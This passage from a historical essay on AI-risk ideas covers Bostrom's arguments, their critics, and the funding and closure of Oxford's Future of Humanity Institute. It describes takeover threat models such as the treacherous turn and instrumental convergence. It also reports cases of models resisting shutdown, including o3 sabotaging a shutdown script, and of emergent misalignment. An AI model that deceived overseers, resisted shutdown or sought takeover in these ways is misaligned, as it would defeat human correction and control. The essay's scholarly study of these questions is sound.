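The objection in the last row is perhaps the most troubling for Bostrom's conclusion, because it does not require anyone to care less about the future. The philosopher David Thorstad has made it at length. If humanity faces a serious risk in every century, removing the risk in one century achieves much less than the calculation suggests. Defenders can answer that the present danger is temporary, because a friendly superintelligence or settlements around many stars would end it. That may be true, but it is a further prediction that needs its own support.

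Bostrom himself discussed a different exception. Someone who cares only about people alive now has a reason to want speed as well as safety, since those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in an online reference work for effective altruists, later writers have mostly used the phrase for the loss that extinction would cause, although the paper's subtitle refers to the loss from delay. AI hardly features in the calculation, but anyone who accepts its assumptions has a strong reason to work on AI even if the chance of disaster is small.

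### The paperclip example

Bostrom's best-known example, an artificial mind whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, comes from a six-page conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He used it to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives and might resist every attempt to change its goal. He also used it to show how well-meaning programmers could cause a disaster. If they made a serious mistake in designing the machine's goals, it might turn the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

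The machine kills people without hating them, because they are in the way or because it can use the matter they are made of. The goal also has no point at which the machine would be finished, and setting a limit might not solve this problem. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had made the right number, so it might go on using resources to check.

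Other versions have the same structure. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* mentions a machine that converts all available matter into computers to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. It also gives Yudkowsky's case of a machine that measures human happiness by smiles and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Measuring happiness by smiles is closer to a mistake a real programmer might make, because smiles are a plausible sign of something people want. Because nobody would ask for the whole universe to be paperclips, the paperclip example has encouraged some readers to think common sense would be enough to prevent the problem.

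The same short paper contains early versions of much of what Bostrom later argued at book length. He wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that the first superintelligence might have no rival. He also argued that it would keep its goals, because a machine with goal X would expect less of X if it changed its goal to Y. He cited Vinge, Hanson's debate and Yudkowsky but not Good, although his statement that superintelligence might be the last invention people ever needed to make is close to Good's phrase.

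Bostrom nevertheless recommended building a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that people would have to face the danger eventually, and that a friendly superintelligence could protect them from other dangers, especially advanced nanotechnology. Suppose each technology carries a 20% risk of ending humanity. The total risk is 36% if nanotechnology comes first, because people must survive both, but 20% if superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology.

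This reasoning assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If building it early carries a 40% risk, and more time to prepare would cut that to 20%, waiting is better even though people must then survive nanotechnology as well. The case for concern in 2014 rested largely on the idea that preparation could reduce the risk in this way.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

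Bostrom spread his argument over several chapters and hedged it more than many readers remember, presenting catastrophe as a plausible default outcome. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People will at some point build machines with about human-level general intelligence.
2. Such machines will probably become superintelligent soon afterwards (fast takeoff).
3. The first superintelligence may then be so far ahead that it can control the future (decisive strategic advantage).
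4. Being superintelligent does not ensure that it has goals which are good for people (the orthogonality thesis).
5. Almost any goal gives it reasons to stay in operation, protect that goal and gather resources (instrumental convergence).
6. Specifying a goal that would be safe to pursue with so much power is very hard.
7. So, unless people solve the problem of control beforehand, a plausible result is existential catastrophe.

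Bostrom did not name premises 4 and 5 until 2012, twelve years after the Singularity Institute was founded. They cannot have started the revival, though they may have persuaded people who joined it later. The book also separated the steps clearly enough for critics to go straight to the premise they thought was false.

### Fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

The idea of a takeoff is Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky had defended a rapid version of it against Hanson in 2008. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. He thought that if a takeoff happened at all, it would probably be explosive. He also wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

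rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

He called the top of the fraction "optimization power" and the bottom "recalcitrance". While people do most of the design work, the effort grows slowly. Once the machine does most of it, the effort grows with the machine's own ability, so a machine twice as capable improves twice as fast unless the next improvement is also twice as hard to find. Like Good's argument, the fraction leaves open how the difficulty will change, but it makes that change something researchers could try to measure.

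A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Cade had imagined in 1966 that the nation with the best machine would rule the others, and Yudkowsky had expected a single project to pull ahead. Bostrom connected the idea to the speed of takeoff. In past races for important technologies, such as the atomic bomb, the leader was usually between a few months and a few years ahead. A project with a six-month lead would finish a one-week takeoff before its nearest rival started, but in a ten-year takeoff the rival would have nearly the same machine throughout.

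Critics of sudden takeoff usually accept that AI could change the world quickly. Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded his own research centre, argued in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) that a slightly worse version of any powerful technology normally comes first. He expected the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. That would still be far faster than any past growth, and Christiano remained worried about humans losing control of AI. But governments and companies would have some warning, and no single machine would be far more capable than all the others. Rejecting sudden takeoff therefore weakens premise 3 more than it weakens the conclusion, since many AI systems could take control gradually or together.

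More recent work has looked for evidence about difficulty. If AI systems take over AI research, there will be plenty of researchers but limited computing power for their experiments. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to study whether extra research effort can make up for scarce computing. They found that it could in one of their two models, which favours an explosion. It could not in the other, which allowed for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments on the largest systems. They could not tell from their data which model was right.

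In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason for expecting slow change. They argued that businesses and public institutions take decades to adopt a powerful technology, however quickly inventors improve it. This argument is strong for the economy, where hospitals and courts have good reasons to be cautious. It bears less directly on Bostrom's case, because an AI company could use its own systems for research without waiting for anybody else to adopt them.

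### Orthogonality and the designs people choose

Bostrom had already told the Extropians in 1998 that clever people can be wicked, and Yudkowsky had separated a machine's competence from its aims in his idea of an optimisation process. The two had also written a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, with a section on keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the idea that intelligence and goals are separate the orthogonality thesis, and defended it philosophically. The thesis holds that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake.

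Bostrom argued that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty lets a rational being understand morality or respond to it. He was answering the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it, as Yudkowsky had once believed. The objection fails if the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom did not want to rely on Hume. Instead, he defined intelligence as skill in prediction, planning and finding means to ends. To show that this skill does not require being fully rational, he borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

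The definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but a critic can say that Bostrom has changed the meaning of the word. In 1998 he had included general wisdom in his definition of superintelligence, and in 2003 he thought that a superintelligence might reason about ethics better than people do. The best reply is that knowing what people value is different from valuing it, as a skilled fraudster may understand honesty very well. The reply seems right as an account of what is possible, which is all Bostrom claimed. In a note to the 2012 paper, he wrote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a machine any particular goal.

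Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, argued in a talk in 2018 and an interview in 2020 that such a thesis tells us little about the machines people will actually build. Most possible arrangements of an aircraft's parts would not fly, but engineers don't choose an arrangement at random. Garfinkel also doubted that developers would first create a powerful intelligence and then give it a goal. In machine learning, the same training produces both a system's abilities and its aims, so a system with badly wrong aims may perform poorly during development, which would give people a chance to correct it.

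Bostrom had allowed for some of this. He wrote that one way to predict what a superintelligence will do is from the competence of its designers, since a machine will pursue the goals they choose if they can set them reliably. The disagreement is therefore about how good designers will be at setting goals and noticing mistakes. Bostrom was pessimistic because of what he called the treacherous turn. A machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that its goal was right. But this applies only to a machine that already understands its situation and plans ahead. Garfinkel hoped that developers would find the serious mistakes before machines reached that stage.

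In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that bears on both positions, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to a selection of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave human beings. OpenAI had not chosen these views, and the researchers had trained the model only to write bad code. That supports Bostrom's suspicion that people may not get the goals they intend. But the model did not hide the change, and the researchers found it by asking simple questions, the kind of early warning Garfinkel expected.

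### Instrumental convergence

In 1970 Good had described how a machine might keep people from switching it off, but not why it would do so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that a machine with harmless goals could still do harm. His first example was a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers take special care, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It need not fear death to behave this way, because a robot that is switched off wins no games, and more computers would help it win. He presented the work at a conference in Memphis on 3 March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), helped it reach people who had not attended.

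Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom credited him with pioneering the idea but disliked the word, because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He pointed out that most people have a reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. He also made the more cautious claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Such aims include survival and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

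Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of a complicated goal because storing it took more resources than it was worth. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals survives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds goals that directly limit a machine's growth, such as using as few resources as possible.

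A more general difficulty is that a reason to do something may not be a sufficient reason to do it. Most people could use more money, but few rob banks, because they would probably be caught and there are easier ways to earn a living. A machine surrounded by equally capable rivals and watchful people might also do better by trading and obeying the law. Instrumental convergence therefore leads to takeover only if the machine can expect to win, and Bostrom needed something like premise 3 to show that it can.

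The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in "Instrumental Divergence" (2025). He asked what rational agents would tend to choose if chance determined what they wanted. He found that they would favour options that leave less to luck, preserve their present desires and keep more choices open later. He found no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. One possible reply is that, in the real world, survival and resources usually keep more choices open. Whether a machine would pursue them would then depend on its circumstances, and an abstract proof could not settle the question.

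Experiments on shutdown have been hard to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's model o3 mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down before the model had finished. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. This looks much like Omohundro's chess robot. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a similar setup and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. The models may have been confused about which instruction mattered more. Even so, a system that removes its off switch as an obstacle to its task is behaving as Omohundro predicted, whatever the reason.

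### Whether capable machines need goals at all

Bostrom's premises about goals matter only if superintelligent machines steadily pursue some goal. Eric Drexler, whose book on nanotechnology had influenced the early transhumanists, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that they need not do so. He expected companies to develop many separate AI services for jobs such as translation, design and programming. Together these services might do everything a superintelligence could, including improving AI, without any one of them having a plan for the world.

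Omohundro had relied on a mathematical argument for the opposite view. An agent whose preferences are inconsistent can lose out through its own choices. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could keep charging it a small fee to swap each item for one it prefers. An agent that avoids every loss of this kind will act as if it were maximising a single measure of value, and a self-improving machine would try to avoid such losses. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that a robot that does nothing but twitch also maximises a measure of value, one that gives the highest score to twitching. Consistent preferences therefore do not imply that a machine will pursue large goals in the outside world, since that depends on what its preferences are about.

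Bostrom replied to proposals like Drexler's partly on economic grounds. He argued that a tool that only gives advice is slower than a machine that acts on its own, so companies and armies would be tempted to build machines that act. He also thought that a powerful enough search for solutions might find plans that nobody expected, even in a system that its makers regarded as a tool. The economic argument has held up well, since AI companies now build agents and sell them for their ability to carry out long tasks. It is less clear whether these agents have stable goals of their own. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the larger models' choices were more consistent with one another. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found the same year that models' answers about values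 could change a good deal with the format of the questions, so some of the apparent consistency may come from the test.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues had models repeat tasks many times and examined their mistakes to measure how goal-directed they were. Mistakes that went in the same direction each time looked like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while mistakes that varied between attempts looked like confusion. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the more their errors looked like confusion, and in several of the tests larger models were more erratic than smaller ones. These results are evidence against the idea that machines become more single-minded as they become more capable, but they do not rule it out. The study measured only failures, and a system could pursue a goal steadily in all the attempts that succeed.

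## The view that patrons and institutions made the concern last

Good's argument had been in print for forty years when Bostrom opened his institute in 2005. Minsky, Moravec and Vinge had also written about superintelligent machines by then, but all of them earned their living from something else. People who stress patrons and institutions think that anyone could already have found the ideas in a library, but that salaries were lacking until after 2000, when a few rich people began to pay others to work on the ideas full time. A salaried researcher can spend five years on a book and keep working on the subject after newspapers have lost interest.

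This view mainly explains why the concern lasted and leaves open where the ideas came from. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the people working on AI safety, makes a stronger claim. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that their cause would not have "catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. The dates and sizes of the gifts help test both claims.

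### How Oxford came to have an institute

James Martin (d. 2013) had made a fortune in information technology and written more than a hundred books. In the early 2000s he was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford, where Bostrom held a temporary research post. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom heard of the plan through the philosopher Julian Savulescu and made his case to the university's development office. Staff at the institute later told a more dramatic story, in which Bostrom sat next to Martin at a dinner for donors and won him over with talk of existential risk. Bostrom can't remember which dinner happened when, and says there was no single turning point.

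Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. Part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, at first for three years. The research school that Martin had funded gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*), which is less than 2% of his gift.

Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, wrote this final report and warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased. He is surprised that the institute ever started. Academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and the institute had none of these. Martin already believed that this would be a "make or break century", so Bostrom only had to show him which dangers to study.

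### From human enhancement to AI

The institute began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The European Union funded its first large project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and was about the ethics of using drugs and other technologies to improve human abilities. As transhumanists, Bostrom and Sandberg were interested in this subject. But Sandberg admits that the staff also took on less relevant work to pay the bills, and that they felt they had to write papers other academics would recognise. They wrote 40 journal articles between November 2005 and July 2007.

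In an online comment that Sandberg quotes, someone at the institute said that private donors gave too little, so the staff had to chase academic grants, which required work on less important problems. The commenter added that donors might then see that work and decide not to give.

In these years money influenced what the institute studied, but mostly in favor of subjects other than AI. The turn to AI began in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. A study group at the institute discussed his drafts and produced papers of its own. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI, where an early manuscript circulated. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, a founder of the new AI company DeepMind. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety.

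No donor seems to have asked for this change. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the school's direct funding to 2012, but Sandberg lists another £1.2 million from the school for 2012–2014 for a programme on future technology in general. Under the same programme, the economist Carl Frey and the computer scientist Michael Osborne produced their well-known estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. From 2013, while Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence*, the insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for some of his colleagues to study the danger of many insurers relying on the same catastrophe models.

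The early money therefore helped because it came with few conditions. Martin's school had asked the institute to look for long-term problems, which left Bostrom free to keep developing a chapter that had grown too long. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topics is worth more than a large sum.

### Thiel, the Singularity Summits and DeepMind

In the United States, private money went directly to people who were worried about AI. In 2006, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He and his foundation gave it more than $1 million over the following years.

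Thiel also supported the Singularity Summits, the institute's annual conferences from 2006 to 2012. At the first, held at Stanford, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke alongside Kurzweil and doubters such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Anyone could buy a ticket, so investors who would never have joined the Extropians' list could hear the argument in an afternoon.

Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 summit, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build general AI and needed an investor who would take the idea seriously. They met Thiel at the event, and his investment fund reportedly put in about £1.4 million. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, also invested. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

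DeepMind complicates the view that patrons rescued a neglected warning, because the same conferences and some of the same donors supported both a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and a company trying to build it. Legg took the danger seriously, so the two aims were not necessarily in conflict. But the investment probably did more to speed up AI than to make it safe, at least in those years, and the faster pace gave people another reason to worry.

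### Tallinn and the institutes of 2012 and 2014

Tallinn read Yudkowsky's blog posts in 2009, arranged to meet him, and began giving money to his institute. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to move to Cambridge. Price later recalled in the *New York Times* that Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price knew Martin Rees at Cambridge and introduced him to Tallinn.

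The three of them launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, reportedly with about $200,000 from Tallinn. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The new centre could therefore hire someone who had already learned how to run such a place, which would not have been possible in the 1970s.

In 2014 Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute near Boston with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. The institute had little money until Musk's gift in 2015, which it distributed to researchers through a competition. Bostrom's staff won $1.8 million in the first round.

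Tallinn was involved in nearly every organisation in this story, as a donor to the Singularity Institute, an investor in DeepMind and a founder of the two later institutes. That so much depended on one man is good evidence that patrons mattered, but he became a patron because he had read Yudkowsky.

### Effective altruism

Toby Ord, another of Bostrom's early researchers, was at first more concerned with poverty. He had found that some health programmes in poor countries do many times more good per pound than others, so a donor who chose carelessly could lose 99% of the possible benefit. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise a tenth of their income to effective charities. The organisation helped start the effective altruism movement.

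The movement's members compared causes by how much good an extra pound would do, and Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste" implied that spending on existential risk would do an enormous amount. Sandberg says the institute passed its concern about extinction on to the movement, which in turn taught the institute to ask where its own work would make the most difference.

The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, came from another branch of the movement. It gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, had examined the Singularity Institute in 2012 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He decided not to recommend the institute because he doubted its arguments and thought it had achieved little. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger of AI and made it a priority for Open Philanthropy.

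Open Philanthropy gave Bostrom's institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, these grants were more than three times the roughly £4.2 million given by the main funders that Sandberg lists for 2005 to 2016. The institute grew to about 40 staff and started a two-year programme for young researchers. But its jobs were insecure, because it offered contracts of two or three years and extended them for only about 30% of the people it hired.

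In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became a second very large donor through his Future Fund, which closed that November when his company went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, continued to donate and has given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on the transition to powerful AI, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, a publication that also gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

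### What field-building involves

Donors and researchers call much of this work field-building. Sandberg says it involves convincing other researchers that a topic is worth studying, showing that progress is possible, writing a research agenda, setting up organisations and finally, if all goes well, helping to direct money to the field. For example, the institute started a programme on the governance of AI in 2017 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who published a research agenda the following year. The programme became the institute's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent centre.

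Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study similar activity from the outside in 2022. In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), they argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people concerned about existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as an ethnography, in which researchers study a group by observing what its members do. They examined four sites:

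- online forums and career advice, which bring people in and help them to find work;
- forecasts about AI, which put numbers on the community's expectations;
- research on AI safety, much of which appears on the forums without peer review;
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions that the community has chosen.

The sites support one another. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, take career advice from a forum, get a job at an AI company and read other members' research in the evenings. By then the student would depend on the same people for friendship, work and ideas about what is true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points to the risk of a monoculture, in which members rely on trust and reputation and outsiders find it hard to challenge them.

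Ahmed also noticed people who had joined without being persuaded. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund so they could take a semester off from teaching, and regarded it as an ordinary grant. Others wore the movement's merchandise but said they disagreed with some of its ideas and liked the community. This is good evidence that institutions can sustain a concern in ways that arguments cannot, since people may stay for the community or the salary.

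The study is less helpful on how the concern revived. The researchers chose the subject because Bankman-Fried was spending so much, and they began their search for people working on AI safety with his fund. This made them likely to find a community in which money mattered a great deal. They were also observing that community seven years after the concern drew public attention in 2015.

### Did the money come before the interest?

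In the main cases, the arguments that donors wanted people to study came before the gifts. If money had caused the interest, the gifts should have come first.

| Patron | Gift | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin | £1.3 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, 2006 to 2012 | Bostrom's papers on existential risk and superintelligence, 1998 to 2003 |
| Peter Thiel | Up to $100,000 in matching money for the Singularity Institute, 2006 | Six years of work at that institute |
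| Jaan Tallinn | About $200,000 to the Cambridge centre, 2012 | His reading of Yudkowsky's posts, 2009 |
| Open Philanthropy | £14.9 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, 2017 and 2018 | *Superintelligence*, 2014 |

Karnofsky's change of mind is especially useful evidence that a willing donor was not enough. In 2012 he knew the argument, had access to a fortune and was looking for neglected causes, but he still turned the Singularity Institute down. Between 2012 and 2016 Bostrom published his book, AI improved quickly and respected scientists voiced concern, and it is hard to say which of these mattered most to him.

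People who joined later, such as a student who took a paid post at Oxford in 2018 or a professor who applied for one of Musk's grants, may instead have become interested because the money was there. Patrons therefore seem to have funded a small group that was already interested and then drawn in a much larger one. Ahmed's stronger claim fits the years after 2015 fairly well, but *Superintelligence* became a bestseller before the hundreds of millions in funding arrived.

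Smaller sums had mattered earlier, when Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. The book took five years, and he wrote it in a post with no teaching duties, among colleagues whose jobs included discussing the drafts. He did not need an institute to think about the subject, since he had written his papers of 1998 to 2003 without one. He might have written a similar book as an ordinary lecturer, though it would probably have been shorter and come out later.

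A salary also did more to sustain the concern at Oxford than elsewhere. The Singularity Institute had donors from the start, but it published little that professors would read, and as late as 2012 it could not convince Karnofsky. Bostrom's institute could invite scientists to a conference in a college and publish with the university's press. The comparison is not quite fair, because Bostrom had a doctorate and, unlike Yudkowsky, was used to writing for academics. Even so, it suggests that the university's name produced some of the effect that this explanation attributes to money.

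### Why the institute closed

In 2020, two years after the £13.3 million grant, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Former staff blame the faculty. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy and reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom tells Ough that he regrets not closing the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

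Other insiders also blame the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The faculty also had smaller complaints, such as staff travelling without risk assessments and a bill for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled.

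Some outsiders connected the closure with two scandals. The first was Bankman-Fried's fraud, which damaged the reputations of people associated with effective altruism. The second was an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians in 1996, which he published with an apology in January 2023. In it he had called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racist slur. The university suspended and investigated him, and in August 2023 told him it did not consider him a racist. According to Ough, Bostrom says the university denied any link between the email and the closure and told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In its public statement, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research.

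The dates favour bad relations as the explanation for the closure. The hiring freeze began about two years before either scandal, so neither can have started the conflict, although both may have made the institute harder to save. Hostility to the subject is also unlikely to be the whole reason, because the Global Priorities Institute, which studied related questions in the same faculty, outlived Bostrom's. Its methods were closer to those of an ordinary philosophy department. Bostrom's institute had become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers, whereas the faculty values articles in leading journals.

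The institute closed because its host university no longer wanted it, even though it had a rich patron and much of its 2018 grant was still unspent. But by 2024 concern about advanced AI no longer depended on the institute. Dozens of its former staff worked for AI companies, think tanks and governments, and the centre for AI governance had left the university three years earlier.

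## The view that progress in AI revived the concern, tested against the dates

By 2024, when Bostrom's institute closed, many of the best-known people warning about AI were computer scientists. Some of them said they were concerned because AI had started to work. On this view, nobody had much reason to fear a program that could not tell a cat from a dog. Once programs could do that and much more, researchers would have begun to worry even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had never written anything.

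The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman described such a change among his colleagues in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides of a talk. In 2008 and 2009 they generally saw no urgent need to act and thought the warnings from outside their field were too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. Selman thought the main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear, after more than fifty years of attempts. Programs for planning and reasoning already existed, but somebody had to supply them with a description of the world. Even the robot car Stanley, he noted, drove "blind" in 2005. A system that could see could use all this earlier work, which made many old techniques more powerful.

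If this explanation is right, concern should have followed the technical advances, and the researchers who made those advances should have been among the first to worry. People who were sceptical when AI was weak should also have changed their minds as it grew stronger.

### A sceptical panel in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 members, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, both of whom later argued against alarm. The panel met in late February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

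The panel's chairs thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced a sudden and powerful new technique, and had already paused some of their experiments. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing". The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Its members suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, although the chairs did not give those reasons in their interim report.

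Some members took the question more seriously and wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, sort its possible forms and study how likely each one was. Members also generally supported research on how to understand and verify what complex programs might do, to avoid surprises. Both proposals resemble work that people worried about AI were asking for. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running study of AI's effects back to the panel, so the meeting had consequences even though most members were unworried.

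The panel partly fits the progress view, because the experts were calm when they found progress slow. But some members thought they were meeting because people outside the field felt urgency, and they mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it. The concern was therefore already strong enough in 2009 for AI researchers to respond to it, three years before the advances that are supposed to have caused it.

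### The Oxford conferences of 2011 to 2013

Bostrom began his book in the same year that the panel reported. By January 2011 he had drafted enough of it to discuss at his institute's conference, according to the programme (Future of Humanity Institute, 2011). On the Sunday afternoon he spoke on the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Demis Hassabis followed with a talk on combining neuroscience and machine learning to build general AI, and Yudkowsky ended the day by explaining why Friendly AI was "not that simple". On the Monday a smaller group discussed about 125 pages of Bostrom's manuscript, which they had to read beforehand. The sessions covered what would lead up to an intelligence explosion, what powers a superintelligence would have, how events would unfold, and what the default outcome would be.

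Much of the argument of *Superintelligence* therefore existed 21 months before the image-recognition result of autumn 2012, which most people treat as the start of the deep learning boom. Bostrom could have revised the draft in response to later advances, but they cannot have led him to write it.

At the conference, Hassabis, who was trying to build general AI, was discussing its danger with philosophers before DeepMind had published any famous result. His co-founder Shane Legg went further in a LessWrong interview later in 2011, well before the company's breakthroughs, when he named AI as the greatest risk of the century.

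The institute hosted a conference on general AI in December 2012 and then a meeting on AI's possible impacts. Sandberg reports that Stuart Russell, a leading scientist, gave the keynote address at another Oxford conference in September 2013. According to the programme, PT-AI's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2013), he spoke about how an agent should make decisions when it has too little time or computing power to find the best one. The evidence that he was concerned about advanced AI comes from sources other than this talk.

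### What machines learned to do between 2012 and 2015

The 2012 result came from an annual contest in which programs named the main object in a photograph. Each program learned from about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses for each new picture. An error meant that all five guesses were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

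The main ideas behind the network dated from the 1980s. Selman pointed out that they had needed more data and several orders of magnitude more computing power. He took the result as support for Moravec's view, which Bostrom also held in 1998, that weak hardware had held AI back. Many AI researchers had given up on neural networks and did not see the advance coming. In this respect, people who had reasoned from hardware trends were better prepared for it than many specialists.

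Researchers then used far more computing power. Burden and colleagues reproduce an estimate that the computing used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to about 2015. Over five years, computing grows about sixfold at the older rate and about 1,500-fold at the newer one.

In December 2013 DeepMind reported that one program had learned to play seven Atari video games. It received only the screen image and the score, and learned by trial and error which moves increased the score. It beat earlier methods at six of the games and an expert human player at three. Google bought DeepMind the next month, its largest acquisition in Europe, according to the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (2016). The founders reportedly asked Google to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. In February 2015 *Nature*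 published a larger study in which the program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games.

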